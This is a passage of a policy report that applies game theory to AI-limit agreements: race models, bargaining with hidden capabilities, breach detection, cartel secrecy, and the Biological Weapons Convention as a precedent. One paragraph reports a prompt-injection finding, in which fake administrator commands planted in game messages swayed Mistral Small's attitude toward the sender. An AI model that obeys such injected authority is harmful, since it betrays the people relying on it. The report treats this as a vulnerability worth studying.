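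Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. The type of promise mattered more than the model. The four models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of another power's way, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Promises of restraint are easier to keep than promises of help, though limiting computing power means giving up more than most promises of neutrality in the game require.

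Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a breach, so a model that tried to help an ally but submitted an illegal order would have been counted as breaking its promise. Models in their main tests submitted illegal orders 6% to 14% of the time.

Messages also reduced the advantage of a strong player. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when no one could communicate, but by only 0.65 when they could, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. The experiment compared games with and without messages, so it does not show whether private messages had a larger effect than public ones.

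### A cleaner test of privacy

Baron and colleagues' experiment with people and Seyedin and colleagues' experiment with language models come closest to changing only whether messages are public or private. Neither experiment has the players negotiate a limit and then decide each round whether to keep it.

A better test would have five players agree on a limit and then play ten rounds in which each could secretly exceed it. Every message would go to one named player, and in half of the groups the other three would receive a copy. Private and public messages would then differ only in who else could read them. Researchers could run the test under both majority rule and unanimity, and record how often groups reached an agreement, how often players broke it and how much the players outside a side deal lost.

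The test would be expensive with people. Suppose private messages reduced the share of groups that kept their agreement from 70% to 55%. Researchers would need about 160 groups with each kind of message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That means 1,600 participants for each voting rule. Using language models would cost far less, but the results might apply only to language models.

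### Newer models and human diplomats

The table lists the models behind the main results above.

| Study | Models | Who could read a message |
|---|---|---|
| Seyedin and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3, Qwen Plus | Everyone or one recipient, depending on the version |
| Lorè and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | The only other player |
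| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | The only other player, or everyone in the group game |
| Sarker and colleagues | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | Everyone |
| Duffy and colleagues, on promises | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, Qwen3, Mistral Small | Whomever the sender chose |

All of these models are older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026. They also behaved very differently from one another in the same game, so it is hard to predict what a newer model would do. A more capable model might recognize that its vote could still save a deal. It might also be better at arranging side deals that others would not detect.

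Some tricks that a diplomat would ignore can work on language models. Duffy and colleagues had players insert a fake command from an administrator into their messages to Mistral Small. This improved the recipient's attitude to the sender 31% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. A government that let a model read and answer its diplomatic messages might be vulnerable to such commands.

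The experiments with students have other limits. Agranov and Tergiman put the students in new groups for every game, so nobody could build a reputation. The students also knew exactly what an agreement was worth to everyone else, which people negotiating over AI do not. And their private messages stayed private, but a diplomat who offers a secret deal has to consider that it may leak.

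## What rivals know about each other's AI capabilities

The students who bargained over tokens knew what an agreement was worth to everyone in the group. Governments and companies negotiating over AI often do not know how advanced each other's programs are. This is different from not knowing whether others comply with an agreement, and it matters even before there is one, because a party's view of its rivals affects how much risk it will take to beat them.

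### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

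A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, because giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/2, and winning is worth s, so the team gains sε/2. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose complete safety.

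If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses safety x/(1 + e), which is x/2 here. Weak teams take more risk because they would seldom win otherwise, so they lose little by accepting the extra danger.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between them, ∆, matters. If the leader's safety is s, the weaker team can match the leader's score by setting its own safety to s − ∆. Winning that way is worth s − ∆ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = ∆/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if ∆ is larger than e.

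If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.25, the chance of disaster is 25% when each team knows only its own capability and 75% when both teams know both. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.25, the chance is still 25% when each team knows only its own, but zero when both teams know both, because the leader has no reason to fear being overtaken. The table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

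| Chance of disaster | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 1, µ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, the danger rises as teams know more. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When they know both capabilities, a reckless winner is likely whenever the two teams are close. As µ grows, both situations become less likely, but the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

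The result is not general, as the third row shows. With less enmity and a smaller role for skill, disaster is less likely when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. The number of teams matters too. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is 60% if teams know nothing and about 67% whether they know only their own capabilities or everyone's, so what they know makes little difference.

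### When a lead does not guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.25 gives a 56% chance of winning if m is 1, 82% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

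Emery-Xu and his coauthors find that when a lead in capability is very decisive, it is more dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In their main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, this happens once decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, open information is safer. When luck plays a larger part, two states that know they are level gain less from cutting corners on safety, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Some states also learn from open information that they are too far apart to race.

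The danger also rises if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. In the basic version of both models, only the winner's AI can cause one, which is a questionable assumption when several developers test powerful systems before anyone has won.

To illustrate the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
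| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union hoped the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete. American officials could neither confirm nor disprove the claim, but they believed they were behind and sped up their own missile program. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

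That explanation does not cover why the United States still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after discovering its mistake in 1961. South Africa is also an odd example of a small gap, since it was never close to either superpower in capability. The cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how often either one operates.

### When rivals can respond

In both models the parties choose their level of safety once, but real developers can speed up when they see a rival do so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

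The firms race if the risk of disaster is low and pace themselves if it is high. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research once they reach its level. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and 5% if they pace. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant, both do better by pacing if racing brings a disaster risk of more than 5% a year, though each would still like to get ahead of the other.

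A firm is more tempted to race if it can hide its capabilities. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and one firm keeps to that pace while its rival secretly races. The racing firm gains half a month of full-speed research for every month it stays hidden. If it must deploy its models within a month, it gains little before the other firm responds. If it can keep them internal for six months, its lead reaches three months of full-speed research. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness about internal capabilities is important for pacing, and suggest that this may apply to the United States and China as well as to firms.

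Openness therefore helps when parties can respond to what they learn, and may do harm when a single final effort decides the outcome. AI companies release models every few months, so their competition is closer to the race that Fudenberg and Koh describe. But a company that thought its next model would give it a permanent lead would be in the same position as Armstrong's teams.

A party that learns it is behind may take more risks with safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These results come from exploratory analyses and need to be replicated,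 and government officials may not react as individual volunteers do.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Parties may find it easier to agree on a limit before they know whom it will hurt most. Na and Shin (1998) made this argument for environmental treaties in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. In their model, three countries can negotiate before or after they learn how the gains from cooperation will be distributed. Cooperation among all three is easier beforehand, because they are all in the same position. A country that already knows it will gain little may stay out of the agreement.

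Suppose A, B and C consider a cap on computing power and decide by consensus. One of them will turn out to have the best AI program, and each is equally likely to be that one. The cap would cost the leader 4 and be worth 5 to each of the others. Before they know who leads, each expects

(5 + 5 − 4) / 3 = 2,

so all three sign. If a study first reveals that A is the leader, A blocks the cap and everyone gets 0. B and C could rescue the agreement by paying A 3 each, which would leave all three with 2, but only if they had something suitable to pay with.

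Not knowing who leads helps the parties reach an agreement more than it helps them keep one. Once A has signed and discovers that it leads, it would gain 4 by withdrawing. It will stay only if it would lose more than that by leaving, for example because B and C would cut off trade worth 5. The parties should agree on such a penalty when they agree on the cap, while none of them knows who will face it.

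Not knowing how much everyone would gain has a different effect. In *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad (2007) found that uncertainty about costs and benefits that are the same for all countries by itself made coalitions smaller, and that learning the truth could make them larger or smaller. A report on how dangerous AI is might therefore help negotiators even if a ranking of the leading programs would not.

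The United States and China have a fair idea of where they stand today, since the United States has far more computing power. Neither can know who will lead in 20 years, and that uncertainty could make a long agreement easier to sign than a short one. This effect works against the one Fearon describes in the first section, where a long agreement gives the parties more to fight over. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in AI.

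### Why a rival's word is not enough

Uncertainty is more harmful when each party knows its own strength but not the others'. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is that states have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it.

Suppose A proposes how to divide a fixed amount of computing power, worth 1 in total, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, they race for all of it, and each loses 0.1 by racing, whoever wins. B has a 70% chance of winning if its program is advanced and a 30% chance if it is not. Only B knows whether its program is advanced. A thinks there is a 50% chance that it is.

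An advanced B accepts no less than 0.6, and a weaker B accepts 0.2. If A offers 0.6, B always accepts and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, a weaker B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but an advanced B refuses and A can expect 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, from the race. The two types are equally likely, so the lower offer gives A an average of 0.5. That is more than 0.4, so A offers 0.2, and there is a 50% chance of a race that both would rather avoid. If A had known that B was advanced, it would have offered 0.6 and kept 0.4 instead of 0.2.

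B cannot prevent the race by saying that its program is advanced, because it would have reason to say so even if it weren't true. Evidence, or anything else that made A think an advanced program more likely, would help. If A put the chance above two thirds, it would offer 0.6 and there would be no race.

But providing evidence of a capability can weaken a government's position. In Fearon's example, Japan could not have proved its strength before its 1904 war with Russia without giving away some of its military advantage. A government with a powerful AI model for finding security flaws has a similar problem, since its rivals could repair the flaws it used in a demonstration.

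AI developers can show that they have a certain capability by letting others test a model, but the test cannot rule out that they have a better one. Exaggeration is therefore easier to expose than concealment. A party has a reason to show strength if it wants good terms, and to hide it if it fears provoking a race or plans to stay ahead secretly.

In Na and Shin's model, countries find it easier to agree because they are equally ignorant, whereas states in Fearon's model fail to agree because each knows something the other does not. Governments cannot forget what they know about their own AI programs, so negotiators who want shared ignorance need to start before governments have that knowledge.

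### What AI companies may tell each other

US antitrust law gives AI companies another reason to keep their capabilities from each other. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, so sharing plans with rivals may be illegal. A company can legally decide on its own to train its next model more slowly, but if it exchanges training schedules with its rivals and they all slow down, a court could treat the exchange as evidence of an illegal agreement, even if nobody signed anything.

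On September 12, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four chatbot subscribers sued the companies less than a week later on behalf of paying users nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

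Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They argue in their complaint that the companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But in the prisoner's dilemma, a company does worst when it slows down alone. The complaint cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, that described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

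The plaintiffs' concern is still reasonable, because companies that agreed to delay new models could also save money and face less competition, and customers would find it hard to tell which motive was behind the delay. The plaintiffs also do not oppose the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and suggested in the essay that the government mediate the companies' discussions, or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

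Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because the legal risk depends on the subject. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make biological weapons restricts nobody's products, so Altman could be right about that kind of cooperation. Amodei could be right about an agreement on how large the next training run may be, because it would restrict every company's products.

Even without a waiver, regulators could publish guidance on which information companies may safely exchange. This would help companies that avoid even harmless discussions out of caution. It would not legalize an agreement to slow down, and it might not stop private parties from suing.

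### Publishing a measure of progress

A company can also publish information about its capabilities instead of giving it only to rivals. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

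Pachocki also proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements of capability. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, so the same measurements would be used to check compliance.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and praised OpenAI for releasing data that companies rarely share. He describes the proposal as something each company could adopt individually, which may matter legally because the subscribers accept individual decisions. But a court might not see common limits as individual decisions, especially if each company kept to them only as long as the others did.

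One of the three problems Kaplan sees with basing a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as coding and receive feedback. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal capability score.

| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
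| **GPT-4o and o1** | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| **GPT-4.5 and o3** | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behavior. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

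Companies' figures are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 91 on the same passage. One divides it into 130 tokens and averages 0.7 per token, while the other uses 182 tokens and averages 0.5. A limit barring loss below 0.6 per token would stop only the second model. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

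Publishing loss figures also has the mixed effects that the race models predict. It can reassure a company that its rivals have not secretly moved far ahead, but it can also reveal that two companies are nearly level, which is the most dangerous case in *Racing to the Precipice*. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength, and Emery-Xu and colleagues associate such predictability with more decisive races, in which open information is riskier. But companies already compare each other's public models, so a record of past losses probably adds little danger. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for openness concerns unreleased models.

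Other measures would reveal more about current work. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anyone can read the figures, including competitors and antitrust regulators.

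Some evidence about capabilities would also help rivals improve their own AI. The race models omit this effect because they treat each party's capability as fixed. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this information could accelerate other AI developers. A loss figure is easier to publish because it reveals much less about how a company achieved it, but it is also weaker evidence of what the company's models can do.

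## How restricted information can hide a breach

What rivals know about each other's capabilities affects whether they sign a limit on AI. After they sign, secrecy helps a party that breaks the limit, because the others take longer to respond. In the repeated game from the first section, each side saw the other's move before the next period, but governments may learn of a secret training run much later, or not at all.

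### When the others find out late

Suppose A breaks the limit and B finds out after k periods. With the payoffs from the first section, A receives 5 (T) in each of those periods. B then stops complying too, and A receives 1 (P) in every later period. A's total is

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

The first part is the value of k periods at T, and the second is the value of P in every period after that. Complying is worth R / (1 − δ), where R is 3. It is at least as good as breaking the limit when R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP, and rearranging gives

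δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.5.

If B discovers the breach after one period, δ must be at least 0.50, as before. If discovery takes three periods, δ must be at least 0.79, and if it takes five, at least 0.87. A period can be a month or a year, as long as δ measures patience over the same length of time. A government with a yearly δ of 0.8 would keep the agreement if it expected the others to discover a breach within three years, but would break it if it expected discovery to take four.

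Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been slow to detect secret activity. According to research cited in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, could be sure until 1991 of learning within six months if a state seized declared nuclear fuel, but it took nearly four years to learn of a secret program in South Korea. AI models can also stay hidden. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that AI companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside learns of them.

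### When the others may never find out

Now suppose B has a chance q of catching a breach in each period. If A breaks the limit once, it gains T − R right away. If B catches it, A gets P instead of R in every later period, a loss worth δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) today. A complies if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

qδ(R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

Solving for q gives

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

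The right side is (0.1 × 2) / (0.9 × 2), or about 0.11, at δ = 0.9 and about 0.67 at δ = 0.6. Patient governments can therefore keep an agreement even if inspectors miss most breaches in any one period. The threshold is the same if A plans to go on breaking the limit until B catches it.

With an 11% chance per period, B needs nine periods on average to catch A. If B always needed exactly nine, a δ of 0.9 would be too low to deter A, because 0.9⁹ is 0.39. Unpredictable detection deters better because B may catch A in the first period, when A has gained little and has many periods of cooperation left to lose.

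B may also mistakenly conclude that an honest A has cheated, and end the agreement. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this in each period. At δ = 0.9, the agreement is then worth 23.8 to A instead of 30, and A complies only if B would catch a real breach at least 21% of the time. A has less reason to comply because the agreement may soon end by mistake and because A risks punishment even if it is honest.

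### When a short lead is enough

Both formulas assume that B can still punish A after discovering the breach. In AI, A's lead might become permanent before B discovers it. Suppose three periods of undetected work would put A so far ahead that it receives 5 in every later period, whatever B does. At δ = 0.9, B would then need about a 26% chance of catching A in each period to deter a breach, instead of 11%. If B were certain to find out, but only after four periods, no value of δ would make A comply.

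How much secrecy helps A therefore depends on how long a hidden project would take to gain such a lead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan relies on joint regulation by the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that more chips would remain unaccounted for, roughly a million of the 20.2 million produced, or about 5%. It treats this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

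If other governments had a 25% chance of finding a hidden project each year, the project would have a 56% chance of lasting two years undetected, but only a 6% chance of lasting ten. The estimate of a decade therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on when the agreement begins. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that hidden projects are much more worrying if governments wait until AI is already rapidly improving itself. Better chips and algorithms would also let a hidden project do more with the same hardware, so a level of secrecy that an agreement could survive in its first years might destroy it later.

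### Does better information always help?

These examples suggest that the parties should learn as much as possible about each other. *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) formally supports this view by showing that players can sustain a wider range of outcomes when the signals they receive about each other's behavior become more accurate. If everyone sees the same signals, this is because players can agree to treat an accurate report as a vaguer one, for example by rolling dice to decide whether to ignore it. They can then do everything they could do with the vaguer report, and perhaps more.

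*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) starts from a practice that seems to contradict this. Companies that illegally fixed prices for a type of graphite passed around a calculator, and each secretly added its own sales. They saw only the total, so each could work out its own share of the market but nobody else's. Other cartels gave their figures to an industry group or a consulting firm, which returned only totals.

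Many of these cartels had divided the market, with each company staying out of the others' home territory. A company notices when a rival sells to its customers, so it does not need the rival's sales figures to catch a breach. But with those figures, it could see where demand was strong, and so when invading a rival's territory would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under these conditions, more precise information about rivals never makes the agreement easier to keep and can make it harder.

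The payoffs from the first section illustrate the effect. Suppose breaking a limit on AI gives A 7 when B's research has stalled and 3 when it is going well, with each equally likely. B notices any breach after one period. If A does not know how B's research is going, it expects 5 from a breach and complies if δ is at least 0.5. If B publishes regular progress reports, A can wait to break the limit until B has stalled, so it complies only if δ is at least (7 − 3) / (7 − 1), or 0.67. At δ = 0.6, the agreement therefore holds only if B does not publish the reports.

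*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) studies a group of companies that secretly chose the winner of each contract in advance. When the group was worried about defection, it hid the planned winning bid from the members who had agreed to lose. A member that wanted to steal the contract then had to guess how low to bid, and might cheat and still lose. The graphite cartel is weaker evidence, because Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that the calculator may have other explanations. They find only a weak statistical link between dividing the market and sharing coarse data.

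### Which result applies to AI

The two results rest on different assumptions. In the version of Kandori's result that Sugaya and Wolitzky restate, the players know the conditions they face and act only on signals that everyone sees. In the cartel model, each company learns some things privately, and nobody can make it ignore them. More importantly, the companies can catch every breach and set their own prices without the extra information.

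When the same information helps a party both to catch breaches and to plan one, a moderate amount can be best for cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which a company with no information about its rival can attempt a breach without knowing whether it will succeed, because the rival notices only if it does. With perfect information, the company can wait for a moment when success is certain. With a moderate amount, it risks getting caught without gaining anything. The best amount is smaller when conditions change slowly, because an old report stays useful for planning a breach.

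A government would need information from inside another country to detect a secret training run there, whereas a company can notice on its own that it has lost a customer. A limit on AI is therefore closer to the case in which more information helps. Barnett and Scher similarly think that countries could stably restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects only if each could see much of what its rivals were doing.

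The cartel model is still useful for deciding what to share. A report that B's largest training run stayed under the limit helps A detect a breach by B but does little to help A time a breach of its own. A monthly account of how close B is to its next major advance mostly helps A with timing, not detection. Some information, such as how many chips B is using, helps with both, and the parties might reasonably share it late or only as a total.

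A total would reveal too little if the parties reported their own figures, since one could leave out a hidden data center. Several cartels dealt with this by having the intermediary audit each member's figures, which the other members did not see.

### Whom to tell about a violation

An inspector or intelligence agency that finds a breach has to decide whom to tell. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing a breach can weaken an agreement in two ways. Other states may learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and conclude that cheating too would do little harm to their reputation. Or they may learn that a rival has gained a dangerous advantage, and break the rules to protect themselves.

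In the model, an enforcer discovers that A has broken the rules and B has not noticed. The enforcer reveals the breach if publicity and pressure would make A stop, or if B would keep complying anyway. If A would not stop and B would respond by breaking the rules too, the enforcer keeps quiet, because it prefers one violation to two.

Carnegie and Carson compare this with how the United States handled intelligence on 13 secret nuclear programs from the late 1960s onward. They used declassified documents where they could, and they count sharing intelligence privately with other governments as publicity.

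| | US expected the state to give in | US did not expect it to give in |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Revealed: Algeria, Libya | Revealed: Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk that others would follow** | Revealed: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Concealed: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. American officials feared that Arab states would seek their own weapons or Soviet protection, and that countries further away would be less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret.

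In South Korea's case, U.S. officials feared a similar reaction from its neighbors but had much more influence, because the United States was South Korea's main trading partner and military protector. The United States quietly consulted potential suppliers, leaked information to newspapers and threatened to cut aid. South Korea suspended its weapons program in December 1976.

All 13 cases fit the theory, although the United States had other reasons to keep quiet about Pakistan, and news of Algeria's program leaked. Friendship alone does not explain the pattern, since neither Iraq nor India was an American ally. The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed but weaker evidence that those beliefs were right, because nobody can know how many states would have sought weapons if the United States had announced what it knew about Israel. Israel's program was also only partly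 secret, since the *New York Times* reported on it in 1970.

### Protecting the agreement or the violator

In this model, concealment protects the violators who are hardest to stop. A state that expects this protection has a reason to rush its program past the point where pressure could reverse it. Concealment also lowers q, the effective chance of punishment. If inspectors find 20% of breaches each period but conceal half of them, q is only 0.10, just below the level at which a party with a δ of 0.9 would comply.

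When an enforcer preserves the limit by not telling a state about a breach, that state may suffer too. In the first section's game, B gets 0 in each period in which it complies while A cheats, but could get 1 by responding.

Carnegie and Carson accept that concealment could erode an agreement over time, because the lack of an announcement becomes less reassuring. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is cheating, and inspectors would detect cheating 80% of the time. If inspectors announce every breach they find, B can lower its estimate to about 5% when it hears nothing. If B knows that they conceal half of the breaches they find, it can lower its estimate only to about 13%, and may begin to arm itself even though A has complied.

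In the 1980s, the United States kept quiet about Iraq's nuclear program, and other countries learned how far it had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave the IAEA stronger powers. Carnegie and Carson think this may have been partly due to fear that American secrecy would erode the nonproliferation agreement. An international agency has less freedom than a single state to hide what it finds, because many states take part in its work.

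A government that discovers a breach of an AI agreement could easily have reason to keep quiet. It might be unable to make a rival delete a powerful model, and might expect other governments to abandon the limit if they heard about it. But those governments might also need to protect themselves against the model, or against an accident with it. Confidentiality is easier to justify when the violator can still correct the breach. For example, inspectors could give a company that exceeded a limit by mistake a month to reverse it, and then tell all the parties what happened.

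### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention includes no inspections, although the original British proposal did. That proposal would have required countries to declare facilities that could have a military use and let an international agency inspect them, according to Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021). Negotiations gained momentum in 1969, when the Nixon administration ended the American offensive program and backed the proposal. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty, but only without verification. The United States and Britain accepted this condition because they needed Soviet participation.

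According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), the Soviet Union feared that American spies would pose as inspectors, while the United States feared that a secret Soviet program would escape detection. Each suspected the other of hiding weapons work behind the defensive research that the treaty would allow. The American government also resisted limits on its own defensive work.

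The treaty opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect on March 26, 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The American, British and Soviet governments were among them.

The Soviet Union was greatly expanding its offensive program at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the program began in the 1920s and continued under the Russian government at least into the 1990s. According to the Atlantic Council, a new organization called Biopreparat employed around 60,000 people across the country and served as a cover for military work. A directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military part, while the Military Industrial Commission had oversight, according to a presentation from CISSM (2019), a research center at the University of Maryland.

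The first major defector from the program, the director of a Biopreparat institute, left in October 1989, and a deputy director of Biopreparat itself followed in 1992. Western governments had been suspicious long before these defections, but suspicions are easier to deny than a senior insider's account. The first defection came more than 14 years after the treaty entered into force. By the formula for late detection, a government facing such a delay would need a yearly δ of at least 0.95 to comply. Soviet leaders may also have expected never to be found out.

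### What the missing inspections bought and cost

Leaving out inspections made the Biological Weapons Convention possible in 1972. The Soviet Union had refused to accept them, so the realistic alternative was probably no treaty, or one without the Soviet Union. The convention was the first ban on an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, and the only one for more than 20 years. By 2021 it had 183 members. A government that wanted to avoid biological weapons could point to a rule that nearly every country had accepted.

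The United States could also give way on inspections because it had already decided to end its offensive program before the treaty existed. It would have kept to the same terms even if the talks had failed. In the game's terms, its T was lower than its R, so it did not need the threat of detection to keep its word. Fearon's argument that states seldom bargain seriously over unenforceable agreements fits this case fairly well, because the United States had little to lose by giving up inspections.

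Without inspections, the treaty was less able to restrain anyone who wanted the weapons. The Soviet Union gained the standing of a member without having to open its laboratories, and other members had no routine way to test their suspicions. The Soviet program was much older than the treaty and might have grown just as fast without it. Inspections might also have missed some violations, because weapons research can use the same equipment as ordinary medicine. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes this overlap as one reason why doubts about Russia's compliance persist.

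More than 50 years after the treaty opened for signature, it still lacks the formal system for verifying compliance that the parties gave up. As with the staged agendas described earlier, a government that already has the agreement it wants has little reason to accept inspections later.

Governments could probably sign an AI treaty sooner if they left out inspections, and such a treaty might work among governments that believed advanced AI was too dangerous for anyone to build. Unlike the United States in 1972, a government that still wanted to build it would be giving up military and economic gains because it expected its rivals to do the same. A rival's hidden program on the scale of the Soviet one would therefore harm it far more.

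## Checking compliance without revealing secrets

The Soviet Union refused inspections of its biological laboratories partly because it feared the inspectors would be spies. The fear was reasonable, because inspectors who search a site thoroughly enough to find a violation usually learn other things too. In an AI data center, they might learn how to build or steal a rival's best model.

### When no level of inspection is acceptable

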